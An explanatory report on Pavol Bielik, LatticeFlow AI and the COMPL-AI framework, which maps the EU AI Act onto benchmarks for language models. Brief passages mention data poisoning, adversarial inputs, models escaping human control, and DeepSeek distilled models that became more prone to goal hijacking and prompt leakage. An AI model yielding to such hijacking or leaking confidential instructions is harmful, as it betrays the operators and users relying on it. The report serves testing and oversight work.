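# Pavol Bielik on turning AI regulation into technical assessment

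## Who Pavol Bielik is and what the EU AI Act leaves open

Pavol Bielik is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of LatticeFlow AI, a Zurich company that tests AI systems. He argues that a law on AI stays vague until engineers can turn its requirements into tests and run them, and that measured results earn trust better than a developer's assurances. He is mostly referring to the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act requires properties such as accuracy and robustness from certain AI systems but largely leaves open how to measure them.

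### From program synthesis to LatticeFlow AI

Bielik earned a first degree in informatics at the Slovak University of Technology, then a master's degree and a doctorate at ETH Zurich under the computer scientist Martin Vechev, according to his page at his old laboratory. His research combined machine learning and programming languages. Much of it was on program synthesis, in which a computer constructs a program that fits a description or a set of examples. In 2017 he won a doctoral fellowship from Facebook. The award notice, Facebook Research's *Pavol Bielik* (2017), mentions tools that learn from millions of lines of existing code and help programmers write, port and debug their own. He was the only European to receive the fellowship that year, according to *Pavol Bielik*, a speaker biography from RegHorizon, which runs the AI Policy Summit with ETH Zurich.

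His later papers come closer to testing. In 2020 he and Vechev wrote about adversarial robustness for code, meaning whether a model that analyses programs still gives the right answer after someone alters the program in ways that should not affect the answer. A year later he co-wrote a paper on software that searches automatically for attacks on AI models, including models with built-in defences. He also wrote a paper with nearly forty others on auditing machine learning in health care. So by the time lawyers met robustness as a word in a regulation, he had already worked on it as a research subject with its own experiments and arguments about what counts as a fair test.

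LatticeFlow AI names four founders: Bielik, Vechev, the chief executive Petar Tsankov and Andreas Krause, another ETH professor. Bielik also sits on the board. The company had raised more than $14 million in venture funding by October 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *LatticeFlow releases framework for checking LLMs' compliance with the EU AI Act* (2024). Its main offer today is what it calls technical assessments of AI systems. Bielik therefore has a commercial interest in his conclusion, since his company can sell more as regulators and customers ask for more measured evidence. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for support from people who do not sell tests.

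Bielik has made few public statements of his own on regulation. RegHorizon's *Premium Videos* lists a talk he gave at the AI Policy Summit, "Bridging the Gap Between MLOps and AI Governance". MLOps is the engineering practice of building, deploying and monitoring machine-learning models; AI governance means the policies, roles and controls by which an organisation manages the risks of its AI. An earlier talk, to engineers in November 2023, is recorded in a short company summary, LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow CTO and Co-founder Pavol Bielik discusses blind spots* (2023). The technology news site The Recursive quotes him on a product that finds weak points in models, but not on law. The one paper he co-wrote on the Act introduced COMPL-AI, a framework of October 2024 that maps the Act to benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Bielik is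 tenth of the paper's twelve authors, so its claims are a joint position.

LatticeFlow AI has also published a larger body of text with no named author. *Bridging the Gap in the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, recounts a discussion in Davos about getting from high-level principles to technical compliance. Its argument is very close to Bielik's, and he may well agree with all of it, but it is evidence of the company's views rather than his.

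Bielik is even easier to confuse with his colleagues. LatticeFlow AI's *Bridging the Gap in AI Regulation* reports a keynote by Tsankov called "Bridging the Gap Between AI Governance and MLOps", which is the title of Bielik's talk with its two halves swapped. Tsankov also put his name to the company's comment on calls to delay the Act, in *What to Pause, and What to Push*. RegHorizon's *Panel Discussion* (2026) shows that another colleague, Christian Mitsch, spoke for the firm on the AI Policy Summit's 2025 panel on engineering accountable AI agents. This report therefore uses "Bielik" for his own talks and quotations, "the COMPL-AI paper" for the joint work, "LatticeFlow AI" for unsigned pages, and "Tsankov" or "Mitsch" for what each of them said.

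### High-risk systems and Article 15

The Act belongs to a group of European laws that also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. The EU AI Office (2025), the Commission body that supervises much of the Act, classes it as technology-neutral, risk-based product-safety legislation. Makers must show that a product is safe before they sell it, and their duties increase with the harm it could do.

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for certain AI models. A model is a component, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its answers to companies. For example, a recruitment tool that uses a language model to rank applicants is a system, and the language model is one of its components.

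For systems, the Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most other software alone or requires only openness about the use of AI. The heavy duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A system can enter this class in two ways. The first is to be a product that other European safety law already covers, or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act). The second is to be intended by its maker for one of the uses that the Act lists in eight sensitive areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III). Because the duties depend on the system's purpose, the same image classifier may have almost none in a photo album and many at a border post.

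Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Some types of system need an independent body to assess them. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider who substantially modifies the system has to repeat the assessment.

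Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the best example of what Bielik is complaining about. The version the EU adopted in 2024 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of all three and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. They must also withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for instance by poisoning the training data or feeding the model inputs designed to fool it.

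The article contains no number, and an example from the European Commission shows why a single number would not have worked. Accuracy of 99% is a considerable risk if an error throws suspicion on an innocent person, although it may look good in general, and even an error rate of 0.1% matters across a large population. If cameras at a railway station check 200,000 travellers a day, an error rate of 0.1% means they get 200 people wrong daily. Whether that is "appropriate" depends on what happens to those 200 people, so no accuracy test can settle it.

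The word "consistently" is similarly hard to interpret. A practitioner writing on Futurium, a Commission discussion website, describes a speech-to-text system that police use in more than 100 languages. Its transcripts were much better in some languages than in others, because confidence thresholds and quality checks that suited widely spoken languages failed elsewhere. The system may be consistent over time, but it is not consistent across languages. The practitioner thinks robustness should include consistency across languages. This is a sensible interpretation, but another provider could read the article more narrowly and test less.

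The legislators saw at least part of this problem. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with bodies that specialise in measurement to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Bielik's demand for tests therefore fits the Act, but the Act leaves open who writes them and what legal weight they carry.

### Why the law names outcomes and leaves out methods

The vagueness is deliberate. European product law usually divides the work between legislators and technical experts, and *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, since updated) explains how this applies to the AI Act. The legislator sets the safety outcome and requires providers to use the state of the art to reach it. Technical experts then write down what the state of the art is and revise the document as it changes. A statute that named a particular robustness test in 2024 would have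 been out of date before most of its duties applied.

The experts' document is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission requests, checks and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Its use is voluntary, but a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities and courts will presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider who doesn't follow it has to show compliance from the text of the Act alone.

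Pouget and his co-authors note that companies may also use guides and interpretations from independent writers. These can appear sooner than the official standards and fit a particular case better, but following them gives a company no presumption of conformity. COMPL-AI is one of these. A good score on it may persuade a customer or help an engineer find a fault, but a regulator can disregard it.

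In the same guide, Pouget and colleagues say that standards for high-risk AI are unlikely to set numerical limits like those in food safety. Food experts can set a maximum level of lead, in parts per million, and people with no expertise can then apply it to laboratory results. Pouget and colleagues think AI is too diverse a field for this and lacks decades of experience with stable types of product. They expect standards that describe a process and still need expert judgement to apply. If they are right, Bielik's programme can succeed only in part, because somebody would still have to decide whether the evidence from tests is good enough.

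### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act's other set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into many products. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots. All providers of such models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and most must also document the model for authorities and for the companies that build on it. Providers have additional duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm, for example from a model that helps with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or that escapes human control. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps), though the Commission can move the threshold or make exceptions.

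Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and here the Act explicitly requires state-of-the-art model evaluations. It again leaves the details of what counts as state of the art to another document, for now the Code of Practice. This voluntary EU text from July 2025 describes how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only compliance with the standard gives the provider the presumption of conformity.

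Commitment 8 of the Code, on responsibility for systemic risk inside a company, illustrates how far the Code narrows down what the Act requires. The first of its three measures is for providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. An outsider can check whether a company has done that. The third measure is to promote a healthy risk culture, which is about as hard to test as anything in the Act itself. Although the Code was meant to make the law concrete, fifteen months after it appeared the European Commission published a legal analysis of how to read this one commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a detailed checklist for the first measure.

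### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and the EU changed several of the dates in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates; the date for older general-purpose models comes from the Commission's answers to companies.

| Date | What starts to apply |
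|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and rules on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
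| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The last two rows read August 2026 and August 2027 until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, with the new high-risk dates fixed in the text, as the Council's press release, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, confirms. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the late arrival of the technical standards among the reasons for the change.

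So no provider has to meet Article 15 yet. A company that tests its hiring software for robustness today does so to prepare, or because a customer wants to know.

Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have had duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could neither investigate nor fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it can do both. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission may demand documents, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It may also obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Officials who evaluate a model need to know what to measure, which puts them in the position Bielik describes for companies. The AI Office has begun to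 hire for this work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would become the office's lead scientific adviser, with model testing and evaluation among his subjects.

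## Bielik's case for testing AI systems instead of describing them

Bielik argues that companies tune their AI models for ideal conditions and think about safety late. The law is supposed to correct this, but its principles are too vague for engineers to act on. Companies respond with policies and documentation, which cannot show how a system behaves. Bielik concludes that safety work should begin at the start of development, and that a company should prove the result to others with a technical assessment, meaning tests that produce measured evidence about the model, its data or the whole system.

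This account is a reconstruction, based mostly on a round table in Davos in January 2024. Rouf (2024) summarised the discussion in *The Role of AI Safety Standards in Modern MLOps* but attributed only some of the points to named speakers. The rest of the account comes from LatticeFlow AI and Tsankov.

| Step in the argument | Who is on record for it |
|---|---|
| Companies optimise for perfect scenarios and treat safety as an afterthought | Bielik, as Rouf reports him |
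| Legal principles are too vague for engineers to act on | The panel summary, with no speaker named; Tsankov elsewhere |
| Documents cannot show how a system behaves | LatticeFlow AI and its staff |
| Safety work must start early | Bielik, in a direct quotation |
| Companies want assessments whatever the law requires | Bielik, as Rouf reports him |
| An assessment persuades customers better than a promise | The panel summary, directly after a point credited to Bielik |

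### The round table in Davos

LatticeFlow AI hosted the session at a side venue of the World Economic Forum. Its *LatticeFlow Welcomes Renowned AI Leaders at Davos’ World Economic Forum AI House* (2024) lists guests including the AI critic Gary Marcus, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and people from BMW and the consultancy KPMG. Iwan Gloor of Gowago, a car-leasing company whose AI model LatticeFlow AI had recently assessed, also took part. According to the unsigned summary on BrightTALK, the panel agreed that the industry needs audits and standards. This is weak evidence of what the wider industry thinks, because LatticeFlow AI sells assessments and convened the panel.

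Bielik complained that companies keep optimising their models for perfect scenarios and often consider safety only afterwards. He wanted safety topics "incorporated from the start, not as an afterthought". Tsankov later gave a practical reason for starting early in the MLOps Community podcast episode *EU AI Act* (2024). Test results affect how developers build a model, so a company that tests only the finished product may need another six months to rework it.

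The most useful support on the panel came from NIST, which writes technical guidance and doesn't sell assessments. Its expert, presumably Vassilev, said that making safety measurable lets people agree on an acceptable level and see whether a system is getting safer. Rouf mentions NIST's work on self-driving cars as an example. A car must detect and classify the objects around it, and NIST wants criteria that score how well it does this across the range of inputs it should be able to handle, which would give engineers something much easier to work with than the word "robust".

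### Why overall accuracy misleads

Bielik is most specific about blind spots, the kinds of input on which a model performs badly without its developers noticing. According to LatticeFlow AI, in his November 2023 talk he demonstrated how to find and fix them and stressed the need to look beyond aggregate accuracy. The organisers' description, MLOps Community's *Model Blind Spot Discovery for Better Models* (2023), adds that models often get worse after deployment as new data comes in. It also claims, without a source, that 87% of AI models never leave the lab.

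The same month he said that customers worry about not knowing where and how to look for failures "before it is too late", and that many organisations spend years searching for the causes. He was quoted in a LatticeFlow AI press release, *LatticeFlow Announces Intelligent Workflows for Eliminating AI Blind Spots*, which promotes a product that searches for blind spots. In it, a customer, Athena AI, credits the product with helping it raise accuracy by 23% on some difficult classes in one model. The seller picked this testimonial, but the underlying problem is real and can be shown with simple arithmetic.

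In an invented example, a company tests an image classifier on 10,000 photographs and it gets 9,500 right, for an overall accuracy of 95%. The test includes 400 night images, and the classifier gets only 240 of them right, or 60%. It gets 9,260 of the other 9,600 right, or about 96.5%. Night images make up 4% of the test but 32% of the errors (160 out of 500). If the classifier got every night image wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 92.6%.

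The average also gives engineers little reason to fix the problem. Removing all 160 night errors would raise overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while halving the 340 errors on the other images would raise it by 1.7 points and may well be easier. The 95% figure depends on the mix of images in the test. A customer with as many night images as daytime ones would get about 78%.

University researchers have found the same pattern in real models. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, explain that models with high overall accuracy often make systematic errors on a coherent "slice" of the data. For example, a model that detects cars may do poorly on vintage ones. MIT LIDS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Salaudeen trained thousands of models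 on data from one setting and then applied them to data from another. The models with the best scores in the original setting got certain groups of examples wrong in the new one. So the model with the highest score can be one that fails a particular group of people or cases.

Night images are an easy case because an engineer can think of them in advance and check. Tsankov is more interested in what he calls unknown unknowns, which software has to find because nobody thought to check for them. Accuracy is harder to measure on small groups of images. With 400 images, a measured accuracy of 60% is reliable to within about 5 percentage points, but with 20 images the margin is more than 20 points. Software that searches thousands of small groups will find some that look bad only by chance, so engineers need fresh data to confirm what it finds.

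The example is also awkward for the simplest form of Bielik's argument, because the 95% is itself a measured result. A company that declared it in its instructions for use, as Article 15 will require of high-risk systems, would be reporting a real test truthfully, but the buyer would still not know how well the system handles night images. Measured evidence is better than a promise only if the tester has measured the right things, and choosing those requires knowing where and how the customer will use the system.

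### The gap between AI governance and MLOps

Tsankov has given the fullest explanation on record of the gap between AI governance and MLOps. He told MLOps Community that some companies went from five AI applications to a hundred within months, and that governance helps them find out what they have and which applications matter most. He calls this the starting point. A risk team can draw up such a list without touching a model, but someone then has to find out whether the important systems work safely, which takes engineers, data and access to the model.

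LatticeFlow AI met this problem when it assessed Gowago's model with DEKRA, a German inspection and testing company. According to DEKRA's *AI assessments and testing in practice*, Gowago uses AI to predict a car's value at the end of its lease, and Migros Bank, a large Swiss bank, relies on the prediction to offer competitive leasing rates. Tsankov says the model is responsible for hundreds of millions of Swiss francs. DEKRA audited Gowago's processes for developing and running the model, while LatticeFlow AI tested the data, the model's robustness and its deployment.

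The testers began with the latest standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which required the data to be representative and relevant, among other things. Tsankov admits in MLOps Community's *A Decade of AI Safety and Trust* (2024) that his team had no idea what "relevant" meant in practice. They asked the bank which data were relevant to it and turned the answer into checks. The example shows why the gap exists and how people close it, since the engineers lacked knowledge of the leasing business and got it from the bank.

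In *AI Governance Is Not Policy, It Is Infrastructure* (2026), the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler also criticises reliance on paperwork, comparing a company's AI policy to a pilot's manual. The firm says nearly every organisation has the manual, but almost none has the equivalent of a flight recorder to reconstruct what went wrong after a serious error.

Dave Henry, then LatticeFlow AI's head of business development, made a similar claim in a company announcement (LatticeFlow AI, 2024). He said that governance processes alone cannot meet AI standards and that companies also need "deep technical validation." The company has since gone further and advertises AI Atlas, a free public registry of AI rules and matching tests that it released in 2026, as a replacement for "manual work and static documentation."

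Henry's version is much easier to defend. Testing a model's outputs cannot show who has the authority to switch the system off, and often cannot show where the training data came from. Tsankov concedes that without knowledge of the training data, a tester can check robustness but not whether the data were relevant or representative. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that risk comes from the way AI systems, computing hardware and a company's governance practices interact, so even rigorous tests of a model cannot verify every claim about safety. The audits they propose include governance records and interviews with staff. Documents are therefore part of the evidence, and tests can check their claims about the system's behaviour.

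### Why companies want an outside assessor

At the Davos round table, Bielik confirmed that companies building AI want assessments for their own reasons. Tsankov remembers a vendor there who didn't care about regulation. He wanted his models to work, because his customers would otherwise lose money, and he wanted those customers to trust the models. In a statement that DEKRA published, LatticeFlow AI also reported "remarkable growth" in demand during 2023 without pressure from regulators.

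The Migros Bank case supports this only in part. The bank's head of risk management required an expert audit, which fits Bielik's account. But DEKRA also gives regulatory compliance as a reason, because the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, requires a complete audit trail. Regulation therefore played a role, though it was financial regulation and not an AI law. SIX, which runs financial-market infrastructure, provides better evidence of independent demand. It has asked for standard methods of validating models and for certification of outside AI suppliers. SIX would be a buyer of the resulting evidence, though one of its staff spoke at LatticeFlow AI's Davos event in 2025.

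An outside assessor can also check a model for a buyer that cannot see the training data. Gowago could not show its data to the bank, because the bank could have used it to build its own model. Gowago instead gave the data and the training code to LatticeFlow AI, and the bank received only the results.

### Whether an assessment earns trust

This works only if the buyer trusts the assessor. DEKRA describes LatticeFlow AI's work for the bank as unbiased because the company had no part in designing or building the model. That rules out one conflict of interest, but an assessor can still be lenient with a client whose business it wants to keep.

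LatticeFlow AI has several interests of this kind. It sells developers tools for finding faults in their models, and it sells assessments of models, including a service that its *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights* (2025) calls the first independent risk evaluation of language models. The company says it has contributed to ISO's work on standards for trustworthy AI since 2020, and it also tests products against ISO standards. In February 2026 it worked with the software company Unique AI to turn FINMA's guidance into a set of technical assessments, then used them to assess Unique AI's own investment agent (LatticeFlow AI, 2026). Unique AI had therefore helped write the test for its own product, but LatticeFlow AI published the assessment, so outsiders can judge it for themselves.

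Access is a harder problem for large models than it was at Gowago. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of the leading AI companies rely on public information and products. A developer that grants more access can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope, and whether it is published. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best of current practice. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An outside assessment of a leading model therefore still depends partly on the developer's word, which Bielik wants to replace with evidence. A smaller vendor that builds on such a model cannot give an assessor access that it doesn't have itself.

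Results also go out of date as developers update models, engineers change the software around them, and users find new ways to use them. Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes a similar problem with assurance cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a system is fit for use. Companies often write these late and update them only occasionally, so they stop matching the system. DNV sells assurance, so it too gains if customers worry about this.

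Other industries have faced all three objections and still find audits worth having, which is the best reply to them. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and the realistic alternative is for AI developers to assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and set up a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Because findings can go out of date, they recommend that each one include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those change. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes quickly. Many of the paper's contributors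 work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in the outcome too, but these safeguards would restrict auditors as much as developers.

LatticeFlow AI says it now offers continuous oversight of systems in use, which is a sensible way to deal with assessments going out of date. But it makes the financial conflict of interest somewhat worse, because the assessor becomes a long-term supplier that could lose its contract.

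One advantage of technical tests over an auditor's opinion is that somebody else can rerun them. A biased assessor risks exposure if a rival gets a different result from the same test. But the rival needs the same access, so fewer people can check an assessment that requires more confidential material. At Gowago, even the bank that relied on the model could not see the data.

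## How COMPL-AI turns the law into benchmark scores

*COMPL-AI Framework*, which Bielik co-wrote, is the most detailed version of his argument. For the paper, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) searched the EU AI Act for requirements that bear on large language models, restated them as measurable properties and matched as many of these as they could to existing benchmarks. They then tested 12 models. The software is free, so critics can rerun the tests or replace them with better ones.

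### From the Act's text to 27 benchmarks

Guldimann and colleagues combined the duties for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk, because one language model can fall into all three classes. They labelled each duty with its class so that a company can find the ones that apply to it. Then they sorted the duties under six ethical principles from the Act's preamble: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, and social and environmental well-being.

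COMPL-AI sets no technical requirements for human oversight, which it treats as a demand on whole systems and the people around them, not on the model itself. It lists 18 technical requirements under the other five principles, 12 of which have benchmarks. The authors found no adequate test for explainability or for corrigibility, meaning how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. The remaining four are summaries of other results or forms for the provider to fill in, such as one on the energy used in training.

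LatticeFlow AI (2024) counted 27 benchmarks in its launch announcement, which matches the number of tests described in the paper's appendix. The authors ran up to 23 of them on each of the 12 models. Some of the others needed training data or software that the developers had not made available.

Every benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and higher is better. COMPL-AI averages the benchmark scores for each requirement, then the requirement scores under each principle, then the principle scores. Guldimann and colleagues use a simple average each time because the Act does not rank its requirements. But when a law doesn't rank its duties, companies normally have to meet all of them. With an average, a high score for polite language can offset a low score for security, which nothing in the Act allows.

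### How robustness becomes a number

Article 15 requires robustness, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing for models with systemic risk. Guldimann and colleagues turned both into a technical requirement called "robustness and predictability" and chose five benchmarks for it. The table gives the scores of Mistral-7B Instruct, a small open model from the French company Mistral.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score |
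|---|---|---|
| MMLU robustness | Answer exam questions as well with typos, dialect or synonyms as without them | 0.98 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Notice that a changed yes-no question now has the opposite answer | 0.28 |
| IMDB contrast set | Notice that a small edit has reversed the sentiment of a film review | 0.12 |
| Monotonicity checks | Forecast a figure that can only move one way, such as a world record, without reversing it | 0.58 |
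| Self-check consistency | Rewrite its own sentences without contradicting them | 0.70 |
| **Average** | | **0.53** |

The model scored 0.27 on cyberattack resilience, so its score for technical robustness and safety is 0.40. It scored 0.99, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.98 on the other four principles, which brings its overall score to 0.72. The overall score alone does not show that the model failed 88% of the items on one robustness test.

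The five scores are also on very different scales. The MMLU score is the model's accuracy on altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Mistral-7B gets 59% of the original questions right, so a score of 0.98 means it gets roughly 58% of the altered ones right. A model that guessed at random would get about a quarter right on both versions and score close to 1.00. Random forecasts would average 0.5 on the monotonicity checks, so Mistral-7B's 0.58 is barely better than chance.

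In the BoolQ test, the model is given a passage, a question with its correct answer, and then a changed question whose answer is always the opposite. A model that always reversed the first answer would score 1.00 without reading the passage, and one that always repeated it would score 0. Mistral-7B did much worse than a coin flip, probably because it often repeated the answer. That is a real weakness, but a developer could remove it by teaching the model to reverse the answer.

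The benchmarks also leave out much of Article 15. It requires a level of robustness appropriate to the system's purpose, maintained throughout the system's life, but the benchmarks aren't tied to a purpose and give one result for one version. The Act also mentions technical redundancy, such as backup systems, as a way to achieve robustness, which a test of the model alone cannot detect.

### What the 2024 evaluation found

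Guldimann and colleagues tested nine open models and three closed ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus). Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are now mainly useful for understanding the method.

| Technical requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content and toxicity | 0.96 | 0.99 |
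| Representation (absence of bias) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Robustness and predictability | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Capabilities, performance and limitations | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Interpretability | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Disclosure of AI presence | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Cyberattack resilience | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Fairness (absence of discrimination) | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| No copyright infringement | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| User privacy protection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
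| Traceability | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Training data suitability | Not run | Not run |

The Act requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, and the disclosure test measures something very close to that duty. The test has 74 questions to which the model must reply that it is not human, and Yi-34B did so only 36% of the time. Small and older models did worse on robustness, and good capability scores did not guarantee good scores elsewhere. Qwen1.5-72B had the second-best capability score among the open models, after Llama 3-70B, but the lowest fairness score of all.

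The fairness scores, which average two tests, need more caution. In the first test, the model predicts whether a person's income is high or low from facts about them, and loses points if its predictions differ by sex. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 1.00, but a model that put everyone in the same income class would also get 1.00, because accuracy is left to other benchmarks. In the second test, the model recommends 20 films by a given director to a neutral user, then to a user with a stated age, religion or occupation, and the score is the overlap between the lists. No model scored above 0.41, but a model whose lists vary from one request to the next would score low regardless of who the user was. The finding that language models struggle with fairness therefore depends largely on the film test.

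Guldimann and colleagues could hardly measure copyright and privacy. For copyright, they gave each model the openings of passages from copyrighted books and checked whether it reproduced the rest. For privacy, they asked for the email addresses of named people. They took the books and names from a public dataset because they could not see what most of the models had been trained on. Almost every model got nearly full marks, and they call these benchmarks largely ineffective. The scores still count in the average. Without the privacy and data principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score falls from 0.84 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.72 to 0.66.

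Missing tests also distort comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 on robustness and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.81, but Claude's score covers only two of the five benchmarks. On those two, GPT-4 Turbo averages about 0.83 and Claude about 0.82, so nearly all of the gap comes from the benchmarks missing from Claude's score.

Guldimann and colleagues say that no popular model met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training and data. This is the paper's firmest conclusion about compliance, and it rests on missing documents rather than on a benchmark, which is awkward for anyone who wants tests to replace documents.

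### DeepSeek and the second version of the suite

In February 2025 the project evaluated models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had just attracted wide attention. LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) covers two distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek built one on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. On the leaderboard, they ranked last for cybersecurity and below average for bias, but did well on toxicity.

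Comparing DeepSeek's two models with the Llama and Qwen models they were built on is more informative than the ranking. After DeepSeek's training, both models were easier to divert from their task (goal hijacking), more likely to reveal confidential instructions (prompt leakage) and more biased, though less toxic. Because each model is compared with the one it started from, the extra training is the likely cause. This is a good use of benchmarks, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the law. A company can learn from it that a model it trusted may have lost some of its protections when someone adapted it.

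Parts of the announcement go further than its evidence. It uses the term "compliance gaps", although a low rank among other models doesn't establish a breach. Tsankov also lists censorship among the gaps, but none of the published findings concerns it. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that took part, used "regulatory flaws in DeepSeek" in the headline of its own account, although the test did not include the full-size R1.

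The developers have since rebuilt the suite. According to ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the second version runs on Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and has harder benchmarks, such as recent competition mathematics and real software repairs. The developers warn against comparing scores between versions, even on the same benchmark, because they changed how models answer, which can change a model's score even if the model and the law stay the same.

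The new list contains no tests for copyright, privacy, training data or watermarks. Dropping tests that gave every model the same score is reasonable, but it leaves those duties unmeasured. Nine of the 27 benchmarks now measure capabilities, up from five, even though the 2024 paper says developers concentrate too much on capabilities.

The history of LatticeFlow AI's public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*, shows that Bielik added the mapping of principles to requirements and later the results for Google's Gemini. The leaderboard is in tension with the paper's stated aim of helping developers assess their own models, not ranking them.

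### Why a score is not a finding of compliance

Neither the Act nor the paper sets a pass mark, so a robustness score of 0.90 does not mean a model has passed. Guldimann and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about compliance from their scores until official standards exist. They also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

Much of the publicity was less careful. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, welcomed the project as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* changes this to "Welcomed by the EU AI Office" and omits "a first step". Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* reported that the researchers had shown how well models already comply with the law. BusinessWorld's *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech’s compliance pitfalls* put the scores next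 to fines of up to 7% of turnover, suggesting that the scores might lead to fines. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* was more accurate in calling the framework unofficial and writing of "likely compliance".

Even with a pass mark, the benchmarks would have to measure what the law means, and interpretability is probably where they fit it worst. The Act requires that people who use a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. COMPL-AI assesses this by measuring calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. In one of its two tests, models identify films from strings of emojis. Calibration is useful, but a recruiter with a perfectly calibrated model may still not know why it rejected an applicant.

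Other designers have tried to stay closer to the legal text. MolTrust (2026) reports on an Aithos Foundation leaderboard that runs models as agents in ten scenarios and checks their conduct against named provisions of the Act and of EU data-protection law. The best of 13 models scored 63% and the worst 7%. Someone still has to decide what counts as a violation, but the leaderboard at least scores conduct that the law forbids.

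Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once most models get nearly full marks, a test no longer separates good models from bad ones, and toxicity scores were already close to that point in 2024. Test items on the public internet can end up in training data, which lets a model memorize the answers. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI cite both problems as reasons to renew the suite.

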